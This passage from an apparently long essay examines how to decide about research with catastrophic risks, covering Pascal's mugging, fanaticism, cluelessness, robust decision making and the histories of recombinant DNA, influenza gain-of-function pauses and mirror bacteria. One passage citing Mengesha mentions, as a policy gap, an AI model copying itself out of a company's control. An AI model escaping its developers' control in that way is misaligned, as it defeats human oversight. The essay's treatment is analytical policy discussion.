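or 0.001 percentage points. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is still worth about 83,000 expected lives, so the idea would deserve attention if these invented figures were right. But the time available may be much shorter than 30 years. Ord gives AI capable of taking over the world an even chance of arriving by 2038. Kent's 50 years for finding the theory would be far too long in either case, since people would have to find it before they could use it.

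The largest problem is that the effect might be harmful. Much more powerful computing would probably also make AI more powerful before anyone knew how to control it. Differential technology development implies that funders should want this discovery to come later, unless the advantage of having humans make it outweighs the loss of time. Kent assumes it does, with little argument. There are good scientific reasons to test quantum theory, and a small grant to study Kent's questions could be worthwhile, but the argument from existential risk doesn't yet support a large programme.

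### A mathematician moves to AI safety

In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September he said he was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Tsimerman left because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and feared that AI could kill everyone.

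Gowers, another Fields medallist and an adviser to the new institute, defends the move by calculating that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the expected number is about 830,000.

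The calculation lacks a comparison with other ways to reduce the risk. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than a better mathematical theory, especially in the short term, but thinks everyone should help however they can. This is a reasonable answer for most mathematicians, who have useful training and no special influence over treaties. It is less obviously right for Tsimerman, because governments and journalists might listen to a Fields medallist who spent the same years campaigning. But if he is right about the future of his field, he gives up relatively little by leaving it. Kent's proposal would use physicists and money that could go to other research.

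Gowers calculates the benefit if mathematicians achieve the 0.1% cut, but doesn't estimate how likely they are to achieve it. The cut would also be the work of a whole community. If it took a thousand mathematicians ten years, each year of one person's work would save about 830 lives in expectation. Even if this figure is a hundred times too optimistic, one person would save about eight lives a year, which is more than most people save in their jobs.

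The case for this work would fail if the work had no effect or made matters worse. A mathematical theory of how AI systems learn could help companies build stronger ones, so the institute should ask Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions about each project. The theory may also arrive too late to affect the systems that matter. And if AI will soon do the mathematics that Tsimerman used to enjoy, it may soon do the mathematics of AI safety too. In that case, mathematicians could contribute most by choosing the right problems now and checking that the answers mean what people think they mean.

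Gowers joined the advisory panel because, with so much at stake, he wanted more people, himself included, to think seriously about AI risk. He did not share Tsimerman's level of concern. He had worried more about climate change and did not know how much he ought to worry about AI. He had avoided reading about the subject, partly for fear that he would feel obliged to act. His reason for joining is a value-of-information argument, and it is stronger than the argument about eight million lives. What Gowers learns from a few weeks of reading could change how he spends the next several years.

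## Deciding when probabilities are tiny or cannot be agreed

Gowers multiplied a 0.1% fall in the probability of extinction by the number of people alive and got over eight million expected lives saved. Much smaller effects can also look impressive if the stakes are large enough. If we count the 500 trillion people who Sagan thought might still be born, cutting the risk by one in a trillion saves 500 lives in expectation, though nobody could ever tell whether a project had achieved such a cut. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such a small probability. A different problem arises when the evidence doesn't support any particular probability.

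### Pascal's mugging

The best-known puzzle about tiny probabilities is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named in 2007. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger will keep his promise, and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal trusts the larger promise much less.

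The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can add any number of happy days to Pascal's life. Pascal gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having these powers and keeping the promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is

$$10^{-16}\times 10^{18} - 1 = 99 \text{ days}$$

Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

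Pascal's first defence was reasonable, because people should trust bigger promises less. But to block every offer this way, his credence in a promise of *N* days would have to stay below about 1/*N* however large *N* became. The mugger can easily add zeros to *N*, and it is hard to see why Pascal's credence should always fall in proportion.

The puzzle also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moves the scene to a modern pub, where a stranger tells Pascal's descendant that buying a £2 pint will pay a brewery's electricity bill, keep its vaccine laboratory open and save humanity from an engineered plague. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has a chance of one in a quadrillion. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, about ten quadrillion lives are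 at stake, and the pint saves ten of them in expectation. Pascal then objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, which lowers the gain to a tenth of a life. At Balfour's 20,000 days per life, that is 2,000 days (the dialogue says 200), which is still very good value for £2.

### Three ways out, all unattractive

Refusing such bets on principle is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9% of the time. Each ticket after that offers ten times as many years and is 0.1% less likely to work than the one before. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

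Each swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept at least one of these:

- **Recklessness.** However good a sure gain is, an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain is better.
- **Timidity.** In some cases, no increase in a gain, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
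- **Non-transitivity.** One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Timidity has strange results. Suppose a timid agency prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Suppose the first plan is then changed so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This seems clearly better. Each further round of changes saves ten times as many lives in the usual case and one fewer in the bad case. After 1,000 rounds in total, the bad case saves nobody, and the plan has become a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. The agency prefers the original plan to this one, so it has to say that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

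Recklessness also has problems, because a reckless person must prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite gain to any finite good. A speculation about eternal life could then outweigh everything else. Beckstead and Thomas do not choose between recklessness and timidity.

### The case for following expected value anyway

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life or on research into a form of computing that might, in the very distant future, support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if the donation has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference.

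Almost everyone finds this counterintuitive, but people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Wilkinson cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. In another study, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson mainly argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse absurdities. One way to reject it is to assume that value has an upper limit, so that extra lives count for less as the world's total approaches that limit. Whether a risky project, such as developing a vaccine, is worth funding then depends on how much good the world already contains, including the happiness of the ancient Egyptians.

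Other ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid this problem but face a subtler one. Suppose an agency would turn down a particular long shot if it knew the level of well-being in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, whatever that level was. If the agency is instead extremely uncertain about that past well-being and counts it in the total value of both options, the long shot can be more likely than the alternative to reach any given level of total value. It is then very hard to deny that the long shot is better. Yet the agency knows that if archaeologists settled the question, it would turn the long shot down, whatever they found.

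The second argument works only if uncertainty is spread so widely that extreme totals are much more likely than on a bell curve. Wilkinson accepts that people may know too much about ancient Egypt to be that uncertain about it. They know far less about the number of inhabited planets, and Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that this uncertainty is wide enough to justify many long shots with chances as low as one in a billion. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some arguments for fanaticism defeat only the cruder alternatives, while others raise equally serious problems for fanaticism.

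Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rational people may differ in how far they will pursue long shots, and that only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. This seems the most defensible view, since every general rule proposed so far has absurd implications. It implies that a funder who refuses to pay Pascal's mugger need not be making a mistake.

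### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a simpler approach, treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. People already do this when they drive to the shops without considering the risk of a fatal crash.

Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores every probability below one in a million treats a risk of one in two million the same as a risk of one in two trillion, and so has no reason to take even a free precaution that would reduce the risk from one to the other. Such risks also add up. If laboratories ran 10,000 experiments a year, each with a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, reviewers using this cutoff could ignore the risk from each experiment, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 5%.

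The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A pandemic with a 1 in 10,000 chance is above the threshold. If an analyst divides it into 1,000 strains with a 1 in 10 million chance each, every strain falls below the threshold, so the analyst ignores the whole risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks the outcomes of each option from worst to best, sets aside a small slice of probability at each end, and uses those slices only to break ties. Redescribing the outcomes then doesn't change the choice. Pascal can keep his wallet under this rule, because the mugger's reward falls within the top slice. But tail discounting is a timid theory, so it faces the objections about the raffle and the ancient Egyptians.

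### Are the risks in question that small?

Most of the hazards in earlier sections are much too likely for a sensible threshold to exclude. Ord puts existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and the median superforecaster in 2022 put extinction by 2100 at 1%. The collider disasters are an exception because physicists' upper limits on their probability were far lower.

The effect of a single project or donation, however, is usually tiny. The philosopher Petra Kosonen calculated, from figures that leading longtermists use, that a $4,000 donation has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of preventing extinction from a pandemic within a century. Shulman and Thornley's programme was meant to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. At that rate, $4,000 buys a cut of about 1 in 100 billion. A government that paid for the whole programme would cut the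 risk by 1 in 1,000, which hardly anyone would ignore. If the programme is worthwhile, it would be odd for every contribution to it to be worthless.

Voting is similar. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a voter's candidate already has a middling chance of winning, and the vote raises that chance very slightly. Humanity likewise has a substantial chance of surviving the century, and a safety project raises it slightly. Pascal's mugger offers a different kind of bet, on a reward that would otherwise be almost impossible.

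This matters because tail discounting protects people only from bets like the mugger's. If the risk of extinction is 10%, most of that 10% lies outside the discarded slice, so a tiny reduction in it is worth as much as it would be under ordinary expected value. Refusing to give up much for any tiny reduction, whatever the starting risk, can lead to disaster when choices repeat. An agency that always prefers saving one life to reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million could, over a million such choices, save a million people and let everyone else die. Tarsney proves that a general refusal leads to circular preferences, provided that any outcome could be made better or worse and that the person follows a minimal rule about preferring better prospects.

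The comparison with voting assumes that the probabilities deserve to be taken seriously. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post, objects to a common way of defending the time of perils hypothesis, in which a writer who can't show that the hypothesis is likely asks readers to grant it "even just a 1% chance" and then relies on the enormous stakes to make the argument. The objection is fair, because 1% is not a modest starting point for a claim that depends on as many others as Bernard's 18 premises. A funder should therefore ask for evidence that a probability is as high as 1%, just as it would for 50%.

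### When no single number fits

Often the evidence is too thin to justify any exact figure. Suppose a laboratory can proceed with an experiment, delay it for a safety study, or stop. The hazard is either absent or real, and the values are:

| Option | Hazard absent | Hazard real |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −1,000 |
| Delay for study | 8 | −50 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Delay costs 2 because the results arrive later. If the hazard is real, the study has a 5% chance of missing it, after which the laboratory goes ahead and loses 1,000, for an average loss of 50. With a probability *p* that the hazard is real, the expected values are

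$$\text{Proceed} = 10 - 1{,}010p \qquad \text{Delay} = 8 - 58p \qquad \text{Stop} = 0$$

Proceeding is best if *p* is below about 0.2%, stopping is best if it is above about 13.8%, and delay is best in between. Two reviewers who put the risk at 0.5% and 10% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should vote for delay.

An imprecise credence can represent thin evidence by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. On a common rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value throughout the range. A reviewer whose range is 0.5% to 10% should choose delay. If the range is 0.05% to 10%, proceeding has the higher expected value at the bottom and delay has the higher expected value further up, so the reviewer cannot rank those two. Delay is still better than stopping throughout the range, so the reviewer can rule out stopping.

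When they know nothing, some people insist on a single number and split the probability equally among the possibilities, so their answer depends on how they list them. "Hazard" and "no hazard" get 50% each, but "no hazard", "strangelet" and "black hole" give a two-thirds chance of disaster. A 50% credence also implies a precision that people don't feel. For example, a reviewer might be unable to say whether publishing a virus's genome would help vaccine makers more than attackers. If the reviewer's credence were exactly 50%, learning that one more small vaccine team would use the genome should be enough to make the reviewer think publication helps vaccine makers more. It usually wouldn't be, which suggests that the reviewer's credence is a range rather than a single number.

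Ranges can leave a person unable to rank two options, and that person may then switch between them at a loss. An agency might swap a plan for detecting new pathogens for one on AI safety that it considers neither better nor worse. A year later, it might swap back to the pathogen plan with $10 million less in the budget. Neither swap looked wrong on its own, but together they lost the agency $10 million. Tarsney argues in the 2026 book that people with unranked options can still be rational if they plan ahead and rule out sequences of choices that are certain to leave them worse off. Tarsney has no proof that this prevents every such loss, but expects that it does. A funder can guard against these losses by writing down why it chose a plan and counting the cost of switching.

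### Cluelessness about long-run effects

In the second half of Balfour's dialogue, the mugger warns that the future of humanity depends on everything Pascal does. If Pascal drives to one shop, for example, he might collide with an envoy who is about to secure a nuclear treaty. Pascal replies that an equally silly story could count against the other shop, so the risks balance out. The mugger answers that nothing makes them balance exactly, and that with stakes this high even the slightest difference would determine which shop Pascal should choose.

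Greaves (2016) described when Pascal's reply succeeds. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes whom the stranger meets and when, and eventually who is born. These effects could be enormous, but no one has more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks people can reasonably treat such effects as cancelling out. Ord and colleagues treated the risk from dropping a pencil the same way.

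Complex cluelessness is more serious because there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and no good way to weigh them. Mosquito nets save children, but they also change population size, which affects economic growth, politics and the environment for generations. Much research policy has the same problem. For example, AI safety research might make systems safer but also bring forward the release of stronger ones. Treating the good and bad effects as equal would be arbitrary, and two careful modellers might reach opposite conclusions because of small differences in their assumptions.

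Someone who maximises expected value using precise probabilities can act on a best guess while accepting that it is fragile. This avoids paralysis, but when arbitrary inputs determine whether the answer is positive or negative, it amounts to betting on those inputs. Others would set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide on the rest. A funder who did this would count the children saved by the nets, which seems sensible, but would also disregard long-run effects that might be much larger.

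A third reply is to look for projects whose main effect is easier to judge, such as cleaner indoor air. Some cluelessness remains, since the people saved by cleaner air will also change the future, but the specific reasons to expect harm are much weaker. By contrast, Clancy's question of whether faster science is good overall is close to a pure case of complex cluelessness.

Lempert (2025) takes a more practical approach in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that experts should expect surprises and should therefore use several models, keep learning, and work out robust plans with the people affected. This approach helps most with decisions whose consequences people can observe and correct, but it doesn't predict what will happen in a thousand years.

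### Rules that need no probabilities

Some decision rules do not use probabilities. Under the best-worst-case rule, often called maximin, people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the laboratory's table the worst results are −1,000, −50 and 0, so under this rule the laboratory should stop.

Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

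| Option | Regret if hazard absent | Regret if hazard real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay for study | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Stop | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under both rules, the laboratory should again stop, whether the chance of a real hazard is 50% or one in a billion. At a chance of 1%, delay has an expected value of 7.4, which the laboratory gives up by stopping. The rules are cautious because they do not use evidence about probability, so they suit people who have no such evidence, and few reviewers are in that position. Anyone confident that the risk is below 13.8% already knows enough to prefer delay to stopping on expected value.

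The two rules can lead to different choices. If the experiment's benefit were 60 instead of 10, and 58 after a delay, the largest regret from stopping would be 60 and the laboratory should delay under minimax regret. Maximin would still favour stopping, because it takes no account of lost benefits. But minimax regret has an odd feature of its own, which is that adding an option the laboratory would never take can change its choice. Suppose the original table also included a rushed version of the experiment that yields 60 if the hazard is absent and −2,000 if it is real. Nobody would choose this version under minimax regret, but adding it raises the largest regret to 60 for stopping and only 52 for delay, so the laboratory should now delay.

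Precaution is a looser idea. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. This is a reason not to proceed at once, but it does not settle whether to delay the work or stop it. Stricter versions forbid any act that might cause catastrophe. They can rule out every option, because stopping may be dangerous too. For example, abandoning work on vaccines could leave people defenceless against a natural or engineered plague.

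A compromise is to calculate each option's expected value across a range of credences and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. With a range of 1% to 5%, the lowest values are 5.1 for delay, 0 for stopping and −40.5 for proceeding, so the laboratory should delay. If the range extends to 20%, the lowest value for delay falls to −3.6, so the laboratory should stop. The amount of caution then depends on the evidence, though someone still has to justify the top of the range.

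When the stakes are high enough, following expected value leads to nearly the same decisions as precaution. If the loss is a million instead of 1,000, and the study still misses 5% of real hazards, the laboratory should stop whenever the probability is above about 0.016%. People who follow expected value and people who favour precaution may therefore agree about experiments that might end humanity more than their arguments suggest. They would still disagree about remote risks, which the first group would weigh and the second would forbid.

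### Robust decision making

RAND's method of robust decision making starts from the plans instead of a forecast. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, the participants first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and look for common features among the runs in which a plan fails. The participants use these findings to improve the plan or weigh it against others, and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

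RAND tried this with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures, counting it as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120. Nearly all the failures came from a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, a drop of 3% or more in the share that soaked into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

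The agency could then ask which steps to take at once and which to leave until later. Checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting if it grew too large, cut the failures to about 30 without any other change to the early steps. The agency also chose to expand recycling and store more water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Adopting every improvement immediately would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. Even people who doubted climate change could support the plan, because they didn't have to accept a forecast.

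Applying the method to the laboratory would mean testing delay under different assumptions about the hazard and the study. The table shows the expected value of delay; the expected value of stopping is always 0.

| Probability of a real hazard | Study misses 5% of hazards | Study misses half | Study misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4 | 2.9 | −2.1 |
| 5% | 5.1 | −17.4 | −42.4 |
| 10% | 2.2 | −42.8 | −92.8 |

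Delay beats stopping in only four of the nine cases, and the quality of the study matters more than the probability that the reviewers were arguing about. Before relying on the study, the laboratory could therefore spend 1 unit trying the method on hazards it already understands, and agree to stop if the method misses more than 5% of them. If the trial works as intended, the plan yields 6.4, 4.1 or 1.2 with a good study and loses only 1 with a bad one. It gives up the 2.9 in the first row, which is small compared with the losses it avoids.

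Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, uses the same approach to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, and argues that people should manage uncertainty through their choice of action instead of waiting for science to remove it. For AI, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that leading companies already have triggers, such as a test result that obliges them to add safeguards. But these triggers are mostly internal, and each covers only one type of hazard. They barely cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their planned responses to such scenarios, so that gaps and conflicts show up before a crisis. Companies have reasons to resist,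 because published triggers would limit their freedom and a competitor could gain by promising less.

Robust methods still require judgement. The water agency chose 20% as its measure of failure, and a stricter limit would have made every plan look worse. The 25 remaining failures do not mean a 12.5% chance of failure, because nobody knew how likely each future was. Yet ranking plans by counting failures treats the futures as about equally important, which is a kind of probability weighting. An analyst could make almost any plan look bad by adding more futures in which it fails. For existential risk, the analyst also has to decide which futures are too far-fetched to include. If Balfour's brewery is included, every plan that leaves out the pint will fail in at least one future, but excluding it still means ignoring a small probability.

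Adaptive plans also depend on a warning before irreversible harm. Reservoirs fall over months, and a city that reacts a year late pays more for water. In the laboratory's case, if the study misses every real hazard, delaying is worse than proceeding when there is no hazard and no better when there is one. Mengesha points out that nuclear safety and disease control improved largely by learning from accidents, but such learning may be impossible for AI if failures become more severe and leave less time to respond. Watching for trouble and then reacting would also be useless against a mirror bacterium that gave no warning until it was already spreading.

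## How scientists have decided to stop, delay or continue risky research

Scientists have sometimes stopped work before anything went wrong, because some hazards give no warning. Geneticists did this in 1974, influenza researchers in 2012 and an AI company in 2026, and many biologists now say nobody should start building mirror bacteria. They seldom had an estimate of the probability of disaster that both sides of the debate accepted.

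### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and give people cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the signers, such as giving bacteria new toxins or DNA from tumour viruses.

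About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for American legislators. They sorted experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and matched the precautions to the risk, without calculating a probability of disaster. They wanted the more dangerous work done in sealed laboratories, with bacteria too weak to survive outside, and they ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the scientists it funded, which it relaxed over the following years. By 1982 altered bacteria were making insulin for diabetics.

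The value of information is a good argument for the decision to pause. The pause lasted about seven months and did little harm, and people could loosen the rules later but could not recall an escaped organism. The absence of an epidemic is weaker evidence for the decision, because there would also have been none if the experiments had been harmless all along. Most of the people who decided also wanted to do the research, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

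The pause was easy to enforce because few laboratories had the technique and most depended on public money. Nearly 50 years after the guidelines were introduced, NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but place lighter requirements on low-risk research.

### Influenza experiments and two pauses

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had similar results. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, explains why this frightened people. H5N1 had infected few humans, mostly through direct contact with birds, but estimates of its fatality rate ranged from 1% to 60%. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 0.1% of the people they infected, and each caused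 over a million deaths. The NIH had funded both teams, which wanted to learn how easily the virus could become more dangerous in nature.

In January 2012 the two papers' main authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they promised not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and not to experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They extended the pause by almost eight months. Three leading researchers then called for the work to resume, saying that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. A year after the pause was announced, the 39 signatories and one more scientist declared that it had ended.

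The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it produced no agreed estimate of the risk. The American rules of February 2013 allowed a project only if it addressed an important health problem and no safer method would work, but they did not explain how to weigh the risks against the benefits. The people who most wanted to do the experiments also decided when to restart them.

Accidents led to the second pause. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that several of its researchers had been exposed to anthrax. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a weak flu sample with a dangerous strain, and six forgotten vials of live smallpox virus turned up at a government laboratory in Maryland. That October the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it later commissioned a study of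 the risks and benefits.

### Why the accident estimates differ so much

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from records of infections in laboratories at the second-highest safety level. Fouchier answered with an estimate for his own experiments. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, gives both sets of figures. The last row of the table comes from the government's study, as summarised in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

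| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly chance of starting a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, laboratory records | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, worker records | One worker | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Fouchier | Fouchier's own experiments | 0.000000003%, or once in 33 billion years |
| Gryphon Scientific, for the US government | All such research in the United States | 0.002% to 0.1% |

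Lipsitch and Inglesby's two ranges come from different data. They can't both be right for the same laboratory, because several workers together should be more dangerous than one. The expected deaths are just as uncertain. If a pandemic kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, one laboratory causes between 200 and 1.4 million expected deaths a year. (The analysis gives the lower figure as 2,000, but 0.01% of 2 million is 200.)

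Fouchier started from the same data but argued that special precautions made his experiments far safer. To lower the risk from 0.1% a year to his estimate of once in 33 billion years, the precautions have to cut it by a factor of about 33 million. Five precautions could do this if each failed only once in 32 times, independently of the others. That independence is doubtful, because people who handle a mild flu sample that a colleague has contaminated with a deadly strain, as happened at the CDC, don't know that they need extra protection or quarantine. If one dangerous accident in a thousand defeats every precaution at once, the risk is at least one in a million a year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

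Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has a different weakness. They treated ordinary laboratories as a guide to unusually careful ones, and they had little evidence on how often an infected worker would start an outbreak. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of the reports involved infections, none of which spread. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if each infection had a 20% chance of spreading, there would be a 9% chance that none of the 11 did. Other escaped pathogens have caused outbreaks. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three of SARS from laboratories in 2003 and 2004, and one of smallpox from a British university in the 1970s.

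According to the same paper, 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. If each had a 0.1% yearly chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be 13%. At 0.01% it would be 1.4%, and using Fouchier's figure it would be about 4 in a billion.

Gryphon, a consulting firm, found that most gain-of-function research was no riskier than work with natural flu strains. For a virus as deadly as the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, it estimated that an accident would start a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's yearly risk to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 1.6%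 to 55% over a century. Gryphon's range is wide, but it is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. The doubt about independence is another reason to favour Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

The study was over 1,000 pages long but did not settle the dispute, partly because experts disagreed about whether the experiments were useful at all. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk expert who helped plan a meeting on the subject, had warned that it was a mistake to expect such an analysis to "tell the country what to do." Rozell thinks scientists should use these assessments to design safer experiments rather than to issue a verdict. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, both from Gryphon, called for more basic research on laboratory safety. This is good advice, because researchers don't need to handle a dangerous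 virus to measure how often people make mistakes.

Reviewers can also judge some experiments without a precise estimate. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments written after the Nazi doctors' trial. Under the code, scientists may put human lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method would bring them. A reviewer who follows this rule can reject a project if a safer one would bring the same benefits. Virologists usually answer that the safer methods would not reveal the same things. The reviewer therefore needs to know exactly what the experiment would add.

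### American policy since 2025

The government began funding the experiments again in December 2017 and approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order suspending federal money for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The July 2026 policy, described earlier, replaced the rules of 2024. It names seven outcomes that federally funded scientists may not seek or run a substantial risk of producing, if the work could seriously harm society:

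- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Under the policy, published by ASPR, researchers whose work may have such an outcome must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Work that might come close to the policy's threshold can go ahead if an independent board finds that it does not cross it. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, though a government group will monitor it.

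The rules set no minimum probability of serious harm, so a reviewer who accepts Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures could forbid an experiment that a reviewer who accepts Fouchier's would approve. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, is quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* as saying the result could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology says the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

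The agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review board are in place. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so much of the suspended research seems unlikely to start a sudden pandemic. The ban does not yet cover privately funded work. A funding ban was enough to control recombinant DNA research in 1975, when nearly everyone depended on public grants, but it would not stop a company today.

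### Mirror life

Biologists have worried about mirror organisms since at least 1992, when a group writing in *Science* warned that they would be immune to attack from normal life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes how early work towards them was funded nevertheless. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million for research to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European agencies supported related projects.

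Kate Adamala and John Glass, who build artificial cells, began working on a mirror cell around 2018. They hoped to study life with less contamination and to make drugs that the body breaks down more slowly. They changed their minds when they learned that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they seldom call for bans, but they compare this research to open-air nuclear tests. They see no unique benefit in a whole mirror cell, because chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without one.

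Both joined the warning that 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. The group wanted the work to stop unless compelling evidence showed that it was safe. They gave no probability of catastrophe, but they estimated that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away and that building it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

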